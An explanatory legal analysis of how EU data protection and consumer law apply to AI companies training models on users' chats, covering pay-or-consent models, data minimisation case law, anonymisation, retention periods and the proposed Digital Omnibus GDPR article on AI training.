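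The Court did not explain when a fee is necessary or how to decide whether it is appropriate. In November 2023 Meta began asking Facebook and Instagram users in Europe to choose between consenting to personalised ads and paying €9.99 a month on the web, or €12.99 on a phone. Many news publishers already used similar models. FlexyConsent, a vendor of consent software, summarises the dispute in *Pay-or-Consent Models in 2026*. Supporters consider consent freely given because the user could have paid instead, while critics reply that this is true only if the paid version is a real and proportionate alternative.

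Digital Watch's *EDPB issues opinion on ‘pay or consent’ model for behavioral advertising* reports that the Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities asked the EDPB for its view. In Opinion 08/2024, adopted in April 2024, the EDPB concluded that large online platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if users can only choose between consenting to behavioural advertising and paying. It advised platforms to consider offering another free version with less intrusive ads, such as ads based on the page a person is reading.

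The EDPB did not ban fees or set a maximum. According to PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog*, it asked whether:

- the fee is so high that it pushes people into consenting;
- people who refuse suffer a disadvantage, such as exclusion from the service;
- the platform has much more power than its users;
- users can accept some uses and refuse others.

Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul the opinion, but the court dismissed the case in 2025 because the opinion had no binding effect on Meta.

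National authorities had been more permissive than the EDPB. CNIL accepted in 2022 that websites could in principle charge a reasonable price to visitors who refuse tracking cookies, and Germany's authorities took a similar position in 2023. The EDPB's opinion covers only large platforms, and Contentpass (2025), which sells ad-free subscriptions to publishers' sites, complained that everyone else still faced legal uncertainty. The EDPB's work programme for 2026–2027 lists broader guidelines on consent or pay.

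The European Commission acted under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission has designated. Article 5(2) requires gatekeepers to get users' consent before combining their personal data across certain services, and to offer users who refuse a less personalised but equivalent version.

On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million because, between March and November 2024, Meta had offered users only the choice between consenting and paying. Meta had added a free option with less personalised ads that November. In December 2025 the Commission announced that, from January 2026, Meta would give users a new choice between fully personalised ads and ads based on less data.

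### How much of this applies to training

The decision against Meta does not directly bind most chatbot companies. When the Commission adopted it, the gatekeepers included Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. For gatekeepers, the rules could also cover AI training. Digital Watch's *Public consultation* reports that draft guidelines published by the Commission and the EDPB in October 2025 require separate consent when a gatekeeper combines data across services to train AI, and do not allow it to rely on legitimate interests instead. The EDPB's members endorsed the draft unanimously, according to the EDPB's *Final minutes 109th plenary meeting* (2025). Under the draft, Google would need consent to train a model on a user's Gemini chats combined with their search history.

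The passage on an appropriate fee is also about consent. A company that relies on consent for training could cite the passage to justify charging people who refuse. OpenAI and Mistral rely on legitimate interests, so someone who refuses may be exercising the right to object, which is free of charge. Oddly, a company that asks for consent first may be freer to charge people who refuse than one that trains by default.

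Even with consent, a fee is harder to justify for training than for ads. A user who refuses personalised ads reduces the platform's revenue, and a fee can replace what it loses, but a single user who refuses training costs the company almost nothing. Many refusals could weaken the model. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and now Mistral all let free users opt out at no charge, so a rival would have trouble convincing a court that it needed a fee.

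The EDPB's concern about unequal power applies less to chatbots than to social networks. People stay on Facebook partly because their friends are there, but a chatbot user can switch to a competitor without persuading anyone else to move. A long chat history makes switching harder, though probably not as hard as leaving a social network.

The EDPB's idea of a further free option would also need adapting. A company could offer a free plan with fewer messages and no training, much as OpenAI lets free users avoid ads by accepting tighter limits. Users could then keep their chats out of training without paying, though less conveniently.

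### Paying to avoid ads, with training on for everyone

ChatGPT Plus is a paid, ad-free service. Anyone can switch off training on their chats for free, so OpenAI isn't selling the right to refuse it. The consent-or-pay debate therefore concerns only the advertising.

A company can't treat a user's payment for an ad-free service as agreement to training, because the Court required an alternative without the data uses that the person had refused. If OpenAI removed the training opt-out from Plus, subscribers could still object under Article 21.

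The main disagreement is whether an opt-out is enough. In a complaint about Meta's AI training, the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb argued that Meta offered a right to object where the law required consent, and that this discouraged people from exercising their choice. If the law also requires consent for training on chats, OpenAI's opt-out default is unlawful for both paying and free users.

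In a decision published on 17 November 2026, Belgium's data protection authority (APD) distinguished between ordinary and sensitive chats in an app for creating personalised chatbots. According to the authority's *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, the company could train on ordinary chats under legitimate interests. The authority considered the training necessary for more coherent answers, found that users could reasonably expect it, and took the company's safeguards into account. For chats about matters such as health, sexual orientation or religion, it required explicit consent, which the company did not have.

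The decision covers one app, and the company had 30 days to appeal. If other authorities follow it, OpenAI will be able to train on Plus subscribers' questions about spreadsheets unless they opt out, but it will have to ask them before it trains on their questions about an illness.

### Paying to avoid training

A company that relies on legitimate interests to train on free users' chats can't lawfully make a paid subscription the only way to object. It could charge for extra protection that Article 21 doesn't require, such as deleting every chat at the end of the session, as long as free users could still object to training.

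The company might give free users an objection form that asks for their reasons, but let subscribers opt out in their settings without giving any. The text of Article 21 arguably allows this, because it lets a company ask about the person's situation. But a data protection authority could find that the form makes objecting unnecessarily difficult. The company's claim to legitimate interests would also be weaker for free users, because it couldn't cite a simple opt-out as a safeguard.

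If the company relies on consent, the answer is less certain. CNIL's position on cookies suggests that a reasonable fee might be acceptable, while the EDPB's opinion suggests that a large company would also need to offer a free option without training. Neither authority was considering training. Training is harder to undo than advertising because the company can't easily remove a chat's influence from a model, which is a reason to be stricter about pressure to consent.

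Mistral's Enterprise customers pay for a plan with training off by default, which is different from paying for the right to refuse. An individual who can refuse easily and for free has little basis for objecting to that plan's price. The practical risk is that customers lose a default they paid for. Enterprise DNA warns that employees on Mistral's Team plan could paste customer notes or internal plans into the tool without realising that training is now on by default.

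### Paying less and accepting training

A company could also charge €20 a month for a plan that doesn't train on users' chats and €15 for the same plan with training. Whether the €5 difference is called a discount for sharing data, as the company would say, or a fee for privacy, as a critic would, the prices are the same. The company's choice of words therefore shouldn't decide whether the offer is lawful.

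Legitimate interests are a poor legal basis for training under this offer. A subscriber could buy the €15 plan and then object to training. If the company then raised the price to €20, objecting would cost €5 a month, which is hard to reconcile with Article 12(5).

Contract would also be a weak legal basis for training. Even if the terms said that subscribers provide their chats in partial exchange for the service, the company could hardly argue that training is necessary for the contract while it sells the same service without training for €20.

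The remaining legal basis is consent. The EDPB's guidelines allow some incentives, provided the company can show that people chose freely. A €5 discount on a €20 plan would probably put little pressure on most people. If the private plan cost €100, many would accept training only because they couldn't afford to refuse. The guidelines also require that withdrawing consent cost the person nothing. On a strict reading, the company couldn't end the discount when a subscriber withdrew consent. A more lenient reading would let it charge the normal price from the next month but not demand past discounts back.

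German contract law is closer to the lenient reading. If a consumer withdraws consent or objects to a data use, section 327q of the Civil Code lets the supplier end a continuing contract when it cannot reasonably be expected to carry on, but the supplier cannot claim damages from the consumer. A company that sells the same service without training for €5 more might struggle to show that it cannot reasonably be expected to continue the contract until the end of the month.

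A free plan that requires users to allow training discounts the price to zero. On 19 November 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina proposed that the Court of Justice treat providing data in exchange for a service as payment, in a case about Facebook's 2015 claim that it "is and remains free". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026), Medina considers that users pay when they must provide data for commercial use, because the data have economic value for the company. Under her proposal, a company could not call the service free unless it used the data only to provide the service or to comply with the law.

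The opinion does not bind the Court, and it concerns data used for advertising. If the Court follows it and applies the same reasoning to training, a company could not advertise a chatbot as free while requiring users to let it train on their chats. Training on ChatGPT Free chats would be easier to defend, because users can opt out of it and keep using the service.

Medina's view is compatible in practice with the EDPB's position that personal data are not a commodity to trade. Consumer law can treat data as payment so that companies have to be honest about what consumers give in exchange for a service, while the GDPR still limits what companies may accept. Directive 2019/770 takes this approach by protecting consumers who provide data instead of money and giving the GDPR priority if the rules conflict.

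## Data minimisation: how much chat data training needs

Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, limits a company to the personal data it needs for its purpose. Even with a lawful purpose and a legal basis for training, a company can't use every chat just because it holds them.

Data minimisation sets no maximum number of chats. Whether a piece of data is excessive depends on the purpose it is used for. To answer a subscriber's question about dosage, a chatbot needs the name of the drug they take. But if the same chat is used to train a model to respect users' limits, that name could be replaced with almost any other drug's.

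The broader the stated purpose, the more data a company can call necessary. A chat about a divorce is irrelevant to fixing errors in spreadsheet formulas, but hardly any chat is irrelevant to building an assistant that can discuss anything, because some future user will ask about a divorce. The GDPR's ban on vague purposes only partly solves this, since "a general chatbot" can be specific enough and still cover nearly everything people type.

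Maryland's 2024 privacy law fixes the purpose for which businesses may collect data. A business may collect only what it reasonably needs to provide or maintain the specific product or service the consumer requested (CIPL, 2025). Someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen has not requested a better model for other people. The GDPR lets companies choose their own purposes, so the limit has to come from its requirement that data be "necessary" for the chosen purpose.

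Two other GDPR rules support data minimisation. Article 5(1)(e), on storage limitation, forbids a company to keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than its purposes require. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires a company to build the data protection principles into its systems and, by default, to use only the personal data that each specific purpose needs. The default rule covers how much data the company collects, how far it uses them, how long it stores them and who can access them.

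A subscriber could cite Article 25 against a training setting that is on by default. The company would reply that training is one of its purposes, and that the article limits the data used for each purpose but doesn't require the company to switch any purpose off. The wording allows that reading. But if a sample of chats would be enough for training, a default that makes every chat available still exceeds the article's limit.

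In 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million, partly because it found that making children's accounts public by default breached data minimisation. Training doesn't expose chats to strangers in that way, so the decision is only a loose precedent.

### *Schrems v Meta*: limits of time and kind

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Meta was using data about his sexual orientation, including data from outside Facebook, to target ads at him. He had never mentioned his orientation on Facebook, but he had spoken about it at a public panel discussion. According to Pinsent Masons' *EU court ruling considers how GDPR applies to social media*, Meta tracked its users on other websites and apps through cookies, plug-ins and tracking pixels.

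In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), usually called *Schrems v Meta*, the Court of Justice held that data minimisation prevents a platform from targeting ads with all the personal data it obtains, with no time limit and no distinction between kinds of data. According to Pinsent Masons, the Court considered it disproportionate in any event to store data for this purpose without limit, or to use everything the platform holds regardless of how sensitive it is.

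The ruling mentions only advertising. A company that trains on chats would also argue that Meta was profiling one man in order to influence him, while the purpose of training is not to learn about any particular subscriber. Hunton's *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data* points out that the Court also considered it especially intrusive that Meta followed people both on and off its platform. A chatbot company that uses only its own chats does not follow people off its platform.

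Even so, the Court was interpreting Article 5(1)(c), which applies to every purpose. A court could fairly ask an AI company the same two things: how long it uses the data, and whether it treats sensitive data differently. It might accept longer periods and more kinds of data for training than for ads, but it would be unlikely to allow training without any limits.

Anthropic has a five-year limit on retention. OpenAI's European policy sets no fixed period for the copies OpenAI takes for training, and OpenAI promises only to keep personal data no longer than it needs them. Anthropic's filtering of sensitive data would meaningfully separate data by sensitivity if it works on diagnoses as well as names. A company that trained on a chat about epilepsy in the same way as a chat about spreadsheets would be close to the indiscriminate use that the Court rejected.

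### *Mousse*: necessity, one item at a time

The French railway company SNCF Connect made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when they bought a ticket. Mousse, an association, complained to CNIL that nobody needs this information to sell a train ticket. CNIL rejected the complaint in 2021. Mousse challenged the rejection before the French Council of State, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

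In January 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a customer's title ("Monsieur" or "Madame") was not objectively indispensable to the contract with SNCF, the French rail company. The Court's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), explains that SNCF could have used a generic greeting, which was workable and less intrusive. SNCF also could not rely on legitimate interests if it had failed to tell customers about the interest when it collected their titles, had gone beyond what was strictly necessary, or had created a risk of discrimination that outweighed its interest.

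SNCF needed some customer data, but this item was not necessary. By the same reasoning, OpenAI may need real conversations about medicines without needing the name of the subscriber's clinic. The comparison is imperfect because SNCF could remove a box from a form, whereas a company must first find the personal details scattered through a chat. That makes removal more expensive, but software already does much of it.

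The Court also held that the existence of a right to object is irrelevant to whether a use of data is necessary, according to FRA's *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment*, a summary by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. A company therefore can't justify training on more data than it needs by pointing out that users could have opted out. The opt-out can still help the company later, when a court weighs its interests against the user's.

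### How large a training set may be

No European data protection authority discussed here reads data minimisation as a ban on large datasets. CNIL expressly says it is not a ban, but wants developers to decide which personal data are useful before they collect any, and then to collect only those. It recommends that they first run a small pilot study, which can use invented or anonymised data, and then clean the data, remove irrelevant material, and keep their documentation up to date.

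CNIL also advises developers to choose the technique that uses the least personal data to achieve the desired result, or one "of the same order". This is slightly stricter than the Court of Justice's test, which requires a less intrusive method only if it would work just as effectively, so a company following CNIL's advice might have to accept a marginally worse model. The Court's test prevails if the two conflict.

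The EDPS doubts that more data always makes a better model, and tells EU institutions to check first whether synthetic or anonymised data would be enough. In one of its examples, an institution wants to train a programming assistant through its IT staff's accounts. The EDPS suggests using statistical analysis to find the minimum amount of data needed to achieve the result. An AI company could do the same by training models on 1%, 10% and 100% of the eligible chats and comparing them.

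The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) list more measures, such as precise selection criteria and filters that recognise phone numbers by their format. The guidelines exclude data a company already holds, so they apply to chats only by analogy. The analogy favours subscribers because someone who scrapes the web knows little about the people whose data they collect, while OpenAI knows which account a chat came from and can classify the chat, or even ask the user, before using it.

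CIPL, which receives funding from the law firm Hunton and more than 85 member companies, thinks a narrow reading of "necessary" would hold back useful AI. It argues that one item of data can be excessive while millions can be appropriate, if each serves a legitimate and necessary purpose. The regulators would agree, but no company could show this for each of a few hundred million chats, so in practice it would have to justify them by category.

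More data can also protect people from bias. CIPL gives the example of a hiring tool whose developer may need data on race or gender to prevent bias, and notes that two German data protection authorities accept large datasets for this purpose. CIPL also cites the EU's AI Act, which requires representative training data, but that rule is written for high-risk systems, not general chatbots as such. A well-chosen sample can also be representative if it includes different kinds of people in sensible proportions.

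CIPL's most important argument is that developers often can't tell which data matter until they have trained on them. If that is true, selecting data before training, as CNIL wants, is partly guesswork. A pilot study helps, but a small one can miss rare failures or improvements that appear only with much more data.

This argument could justify keeping every chat, since any of them might turn out to be useful. But CIPL opposes collecting data just because they would be "nice to have". It judges necessity by whether the benefit of adding data levels off as the dataset grows, so a company that had never checked this would also fail its test.

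CIPL also describes a pharmaceutical company that wanted the records of all active patients at the medical centres taking part in a prostate cancer study, although most of them did not have the disease. CNIL refused the request. An AI company that took every subscriber's chats to improve its coding assistant would have a similar problem.

### Whether training needs subscribers' chats as well

According to figures reported for July 2026, ChatGPT had roughly 25 other users for every Plus or Pro subscriber. Those users' chats give OpenAI plenty of examples of people asking for recipes or help with a cover letter. A subscriber could therefore argue that their chats are unnecessary for training.

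Data minimisation limits how much data a company takes, but doesn't by itself determine whose. If a subscriber argues that training on their chats is unnecessary because free users' chats would be enough, a free user could make the same argument whenever subscribers' chats would be enough. OpenAI could comply by drawing a modest sample from both groups. A court would need another reason, such as what people expect when they pay, to exclude subscribers altogether.

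The company's best reply is that some subscribers do things that free users rarely do. A programmer on a paid plan may work with a coding agent for hours, let it change dozens of files, and then abandon the approach when the tests fail. Such sessions are less common on free plans because the limits are tighter. A model that has to handle long projects could learn from the point where the programmer gave up, and many short questions about Python would not replace that.

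This is a good argument for using coding sessions but a poor one for a default that also covers the same subscriber's chats about an illness, because the coding sessions are what make the subscriber's data distinctive. Those sessions also need filtering, since they can contain passwords, customer records and colleagues' names.

A company can also get training material for programming by writing its own tasks, using open-source projects, running automatic tests on the code, and paying programmers to work with the agent. Tests show whether a program runs, but not whether it is the program the user wanted, so real sessions probably retain some value. The company could measure that value by training one model with subscribers' sessions and one without, and comparing them on long projects. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a comparison.

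### Less intrusive methods and their cost

The simplest way to use less chat data is to train on a sample. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an open model on about 14,000 conversations, its AlpacaEval score rose by 2.6 percentage points, so a tiny fraction of the chats a large company receives can produce a useful improvement. But the experiment doesn't show where the gains would stop, and a company working on a much stronger model may need more chats to find rarer mistakes.

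Suppose a mistake occurs in one chat out of 100,000. A random sample of 14,000 chats would have about a 13% chance of containing at least one example, and the company would need about ten million chats to expect a hundred examples. It could instead use software to search all eligible chats for the mistake and keep only the matches. The search is itself a use of personal data and needs its own justification, but far fewer chats would reach contractors or a training set.

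Removing identifiers should do little to reduce a chat's training value when the details are incidental. If software replaces the clinic's name with an invented one, the model can still learn from the chat to listen to the user. Removal does more harm when the sensitive detail is part of what the model needs to learn. A chat about drug interactions is useless for training without the drug names, and substituting another drug could make a correct answer dangerously wrong.

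Filters also miss some personal data. OpenAI's Privacy Filter caught 98% of personal details on a benchmark, and at that rate a filter would leave 20,000 in every million. The rate for real chats could be better or worse.

Opt-in panels can be large. The WildChat project gathered about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. People who accept that offer aren't typical, and few would discuss something as private as a divorce knowing the chat will be shared. A company could pay a more varied panel and give extra weight to underrepresented groups, but it can correct only for differences it knows about.

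**Synthetic data** is text that a model writes for training. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a fairly small model released in December 2024, largely on such text. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, which had helped write that text, on tests of maths and graduate-level science. But it had trouble following detailed instructions strictly, which is the kind of failure that users' complaints reveal. Microsoft had not focused on that skill and expected more targeted synthetic data to improve it.

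The company still has to know what real users ask for. Apple described one way to find out in April 2025. It writes synthetic emails and sends numerical representations of them to the devices of people who have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares these with a few of the owner's emails and reports which is closest, with noise deliberately added to the answer. Apple learns which synthetic emails are realistic without collecting the real ones. A chatbot company already has its users' chats on its servers, so this method would protect their privacy less, but the company could use a similar comparison to avoid training directly on the chats.

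**Differential privacy** gives a mathematical guarantee. During training, the company limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise. For any set of possible results S, and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, the training method M must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn from the finished model about whether a particular example was in the data. Google used ε = 2 and a very small δ for VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights released in September 2025. If we ignore δ, adding or removing one example can make any result at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

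Google estimated that training with differential privacy produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. However, Google used differential privacy throughout VaultGemma's training. A company that used it only when training on chats would probably lose less quality.

The protection also depends on what counts as "one example", which in VaultGemma was a passage of 1,024 tokens. A guarantee for each passage would give much weaker protection to a subscriber who mentions the same illness in fifty chats, and protecting everything one person writes requires more noise. A larger dataset reduces the effect of that noise, so differential privacy can give a company a reason to use more chats. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent contractors from reading the chats before training.

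Under the Court's "just as effectively" standard, a company could probably refuse to train its whole model with differential privacy. It would find it harder to explain why it didn't sample everyday chats, mask incidental details and leave out health chats it doesn't need. CIPL warns that privacy techniques can degrade a model when developers apply them badly. That is a reason to test them, and only the company can run the test on its own chats.

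### When "de-identified" chats are still personal data

OpenAI says that it will keep de-identified information in that form and will not try to re-identify anyone unless the law requires it. If the chats in a training set were truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to them, and the company could keep as many as it liked for as long as it liked. (Whether the finished model contains personal data is a separate matter.)

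In the leading case, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed bank, to comment on whether they deserved compensation. The SRB replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which never received the key linking codes to people. Some commenters complained to the EDPS that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

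The Court of Justice decided the case, *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data are not personal data for everyone in all circumstances, and may be anonymous for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the writers. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which held the key, as the lawyer Cédric Burton explains in *Rethinking Personal Data*. The SRB also had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte.

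OpenAI is in the SRB's position because it collected the chats and knows whose accounts they came from. If it keeps a key linking the de-identified copies to those accounts, the copies are still personal data for OpenAI. The original chat also normally stays in the subscriber's account until the subscriber deletes it. Even without the key, anyone with access to both the copy and the accounts could find the author by searching the accounts for a distinctive sentence from the copy.

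The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) follow the Court in making anonymity depend on what a particular organisation can do with the data. They are meant to replace a 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). One of the draft's three criteria is that nobody can isolate a person's record. The other two, according to William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, are that nobody can link a record to the same person's record in another dataset and that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from it. A copy of a chat that matches the one in someone's account seems to fail the linkage criterion.

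A company that fails a criterion can still show that identification is unrealistic in practice. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft considers legal and practical barriers as well as cost and technology. OpenAI could point to separate systems, strict access controls and its promise not to re-identify people. That promise is a fairly weak barrier by itself, because OpenAI can rewrite it. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), and the final text could still change.

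The Court also held that personal opinions are by nature linked to the people who express them. Burton concludes that companies should treat opinions as personal data by default, even if they later anonymise them for sharing. That is sensible for the company that collected them, but the same opinions may not be personal data for others, because the author must also be identifiable. The Court accepted that Deloitte might have been unable to identify anyone.

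An outside firm that rates chats for OpenAI could be in a similar position to Deloitte if it sees no user IDs and the text doesn't identify anyone. But Burton points out that the Court treated Deloitte as fairly independent and did not say whether the same reasoning would apply to a processor working on a controller's instructions.

When a subscriber deletes a chat, OpenAI keeps any copy it has already de-identified for training. If OpenAI can still identify the chat's author, that copy is personal data, and the subscriber can in principle ask OpenAI to erase it. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that shows it can't identify the person may refuse, unless the person provides information that makes identification possible. A subscriber who saved the chat's text could do this by providing it.

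### Thirty days or five years

The storage period can affect the amount of data as much as the choice of chats does. Suppose a company has one million subscribers who each start 300 chats a year, at a steady rate. It receives 300 million chats a year, and the number it holds for training at any time is 300 million multiplied by the storage period in years. If one chat in fifty is about health, the company holds 6 million health chats for each year of storage.

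| Storage period | Chats held | Compared with 30 days | Health chats held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | About 25 million | 1 | About 0.5 million |
| Two years | 600 million | 24 times as many | 12 million |
| Five years | 1.5 billion | 61 times as many | 30 million |

Anthropic keeps chats for five years when training is on. A thief who copied the five-year store would get about 61 times as many chats as one who copied the 30-day store. The difference would be smaller for subscribers who never delete chats, because the originals would remain in their accounts. Even then, a shorter period would reduce the number of chats available for training and to the people who work on it.

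CNIL expects a company to plan the storage period and tell users what it is. Once developers no longer need the data for their daily work, the company should in principle delete them. It may keep them longer to maintain or improve the product if it stores them separately and restricts access. CIPL wants more flexibility, because developers may need old data to correct a bias they discover later. But it also expects a company to document why it still needs each category of data.

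When Anthropic introduced the five-year retention period in August 2025, it said the models it was then releasing had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and that consistent data help throughout that process. It also wanted long-term data to improve the systems that detect misuse. The development cycle is a good reason to keep some chats for two years. Reusing the same chats for the next model could justify a longer period, but Anthropic would then have to show that newer chats can't replace them. Detecting misuse is a different purpose, and most chats about recipes or illnesses would contribute little to it.

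Anthropic could also set different retention periods for different material. It might delete unselected chats after a few months and, until the next model is finished, keep the masked excerpts that its engineers used. If it later found a bias, it could test the new model on those excerpts and on newly collected chats, so it would not need to keep everyone's conversations for five years.

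## The proposed GDPR article on AI training

The EU may soon settle part of the dispute over the legal basis for training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part amending the AI Act became law in July 2026. The other part, which would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies and data breaches, still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

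Article 88c of the Commission's proposal would state that legitimate interests can support using personal data to develop and operate AI. A company would still have to pass the existing necessity and balancing tests. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the safeguards the company would have to provide as data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object. The unconditional right would be new, since Article 21 currently lets people object to training only on grounds relating to their particular situation.

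A second provision, Article 9(2)(k), concerns sensitive data that remains in training sets. Anyone who trains on huge amounts of text will collect some diagnoses and political opinions by accident. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that a strict reading of Article 9 would therefore make large-scale training permanently unlawful. The new exception would cover this data if the company had taken measures to keep it out. The company would also have to remove any it found or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep the model from revealing it.

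### How the article disappeared and came back

In a joint opinion published in February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS favoured letting companies rely on legitimate interests for AI if safeguards were in place, according to Agence Europe (2026). They also wanted a clearer scope for the sensitive-data exception, as the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* record.

Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency, wrote the first compromise drafts. Its February draft deleted several of the Commission's other GDPR changes but left the AI provisions open. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletions but still thought it safest to reject the whole package.

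The draft of 15 April dropped Article 88c. Agence Europe reported the matter as closed in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but by 21 May much of Article 88c's content had moved into a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but is not itself binding. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, notes that the recital omitted the unconditional right to object. The sensitive-data exception survived in a narrower form.

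The Council had hoped to agree on a position in June. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that Germany and seven other countries, including Italy and Poland, asked for more time. In a joint appeal, FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), more than 30 industry associations also asked for more time and warned against putting speed before competitiveness.

Ireland took over the presidency in July, and in September a leaked Irish draft restored the article as Article 88bis. ETUCE, a federation of education unions, objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft omitted the Commission's safeguards on children, data minimisation, transparency and objection. According to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), Ireland then added a reference to the Article 21 right to object, which some governments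 had requested.

The Council adopted its position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany's government had pushed for larger changes to the GDPR, such as exempting certain companies altogether, and wanted stronger protection for trade secrets. Its vote was not a protest against easier AI training.

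As of early December 2026, Article 88bis has no legal force. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and can then start negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission. Its two lead negotiators have more than 1,500 amendments to work through, and they disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants real deregulation.

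### What the Council's text would change

According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), Article 88bis of the Council's text would allow a company to use personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). The table compares this with current law and the Commission's proposal.

| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
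|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests for AI training | Possible, but the GDPR does not mention AI | Named in Article 88c | Named in Article 88bis |
| Balancing test | Required | Required | Required |
| Right to object | Depends on the person's situation | Unconditional | Article 21, as today |
| Safeguards | General duties | General duties, plus specific ones for AI | Mostly a reference to general duties |
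| Sensitive data left in training sets | Prohibited unless an existing exception applies | New exception | New exception, limited to incidental leftovers |

The balancing test would remain because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). Purpose limitation and data minimisation would also still apply, because Article 88bis would supply only a legal basis. Under current law, the EDPB likewise accepts legitimate interests as a possible basis for web scraping but still applies both principles.

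The Council's version, however, drops the requirement in the Commission's proposed Article 88c that companies respect data minimisation when they select training data. A subscriber could have cited this requirement against a default that makes every chat available for training. Under the Council's version, the subscriber would have to rely on the GDPR's general data minimisation principle, whose application to large training sets is less certain.

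The package's definition of scientific research could also affect purpose limitation, because the GDPR presumes that reusing data for research is compatible with the original purpose. According to Barczentewicz, the May draft required research to be autonomous and independent and to produce "verifiable and transparent results". A company that keeps its data and methods secret would struggle to show that training its next chatbot meets that definition.

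The Council would add a rule that coded data are not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people concerned. A processor would always remain subject to the GDPR, so if OpenAI hires an outside firm to rate chats on its instructions, removing the user IDs would not free the firm from its duties. The Court of Justice left open in *EDPS v SRB* whether removing such identifiers frees a processor from the GDPR.

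### Whether nearly any use of AI would become lawful

Max Schrems's group noyb has attacked the article as a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the article would automatically make any processing of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful, because the law would assume that the company's interest outweighs the user's.

The reported wording of Article 88bis would not automatically permit AI training on personal data. It refers to Article 6(1)(f), which does not apply where the person's interests or rights override the company's. OpenAI would still have to explain why its interest in better models outweighs a subscriber's interest in keeping a chat about their divorce private.

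The article could still influence that decision. ETUCE fears that it would create a presumption that AI development is of great value to society, which would tilt the balance against students and teachers. A company could build a legal argument on this, because courts usually assume that lawmakers add a provision for a reason, and an article that left every case as before would seem pointless. The subscriber could answer that the article's purpose is to confirm that AI development can be a legitimate interest, without deciding whose interests prevail when they conflict. I think the subscriber has the better reading, but the company's is plausible enough that the final text should rule it out.

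noyb also warns that companies could use data that people entered decades ago, including chats. This overlooks the compatibility test, which a new legal basis does not replace. Anthropic's earlier promise about Claude chats, for example, would still count against training on them, though some reuse of old data without such a promise might pass.

noyb also argues that the Council's safeguards add nothing, because Article 21 and the general duty in Article 24 to take suitable measures would apply anyway. That is correct for Article 24 and almost correct for Article 21. The general right to object in Article 21 currently covers only uses based on legitimate interests or a public task. According to Cornelißen, the Council's text would apply Article 21 to AI whatever the legal basis, so a company that based training on a contract would also have to deal with objections. OpenAI and Anthropic already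 rely on legitimate interests for default training, so their subscribers would gain nothing.

noyb is on firmer ground about the article's breadth. It covers the operation of AI as well as its development, and many ordinary products now contain some AI. A company that analyses customer records with conventional statistics would have no special article to cite, while a competitor that ran the same records through a language model would. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected for a related reason, arguing that the GDPR should stay neutral between technologies. Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify the use of real data, and to anonymise them.

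### The case for legal certainty

Supporters of the article argue first that the current law is too uncertain. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 gives developers a test but leaves most questions about its application open, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. A developer may spend years and a lot of money on a model before learning whether its legal basis for training was valid.

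Barczentewicz, who writes for the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, saw the Commission's proposal as a bargain in which developers would get a clearer legal basis and people would get an unconditional right to object. EAIF (2026), an industry statement, described Article 88c as a clarification that kept the balancing test and came with stronger safeguards. Salla made the broader economic argument that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

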